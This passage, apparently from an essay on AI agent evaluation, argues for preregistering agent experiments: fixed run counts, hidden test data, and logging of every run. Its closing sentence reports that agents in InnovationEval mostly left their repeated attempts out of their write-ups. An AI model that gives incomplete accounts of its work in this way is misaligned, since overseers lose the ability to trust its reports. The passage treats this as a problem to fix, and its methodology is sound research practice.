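Most of these selection effects depend on choices that a developer can make after seeing the scores. Preregistration means publishing those choices beforehand. For an agent, the plan would list the problems, the number of runs for each method, the rule for choosing the final candidate, the test data and the main comparison with the baseline. Readers would then know how many chances each method had, and a run that went badly would still count.

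Hu and Tang's study shows the difference registration can make. In their exploratory runs, with three random seeds per setting, loops got worse when there were no real improvements to find. The effect did not reappear in the registered study, which used eight seeds. Two stricter rules they had designed for accepting changes also failed to beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better. They reported both negative results. Without registration, a team could have published only the exploratory runs and sincerely believed them.

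A developer can't plan in advance for a surprising discovery, and a proof or a circle packing can be valid without a plan. When an agent finds something unexpected in noisy data, the developer can report it as exploratory, then register a new test and run it on fresh data.

Preregistration is easier to enforce for agents than for people, because software controls what an agent can see. The program that runs the experiment can keep the test data hidden, release one score at the end and log every run. In InnovationEval, with a fixed number of runs and an automatic log, readers could have seen the repeated attempts that the agents mostly left out of their write-ups.
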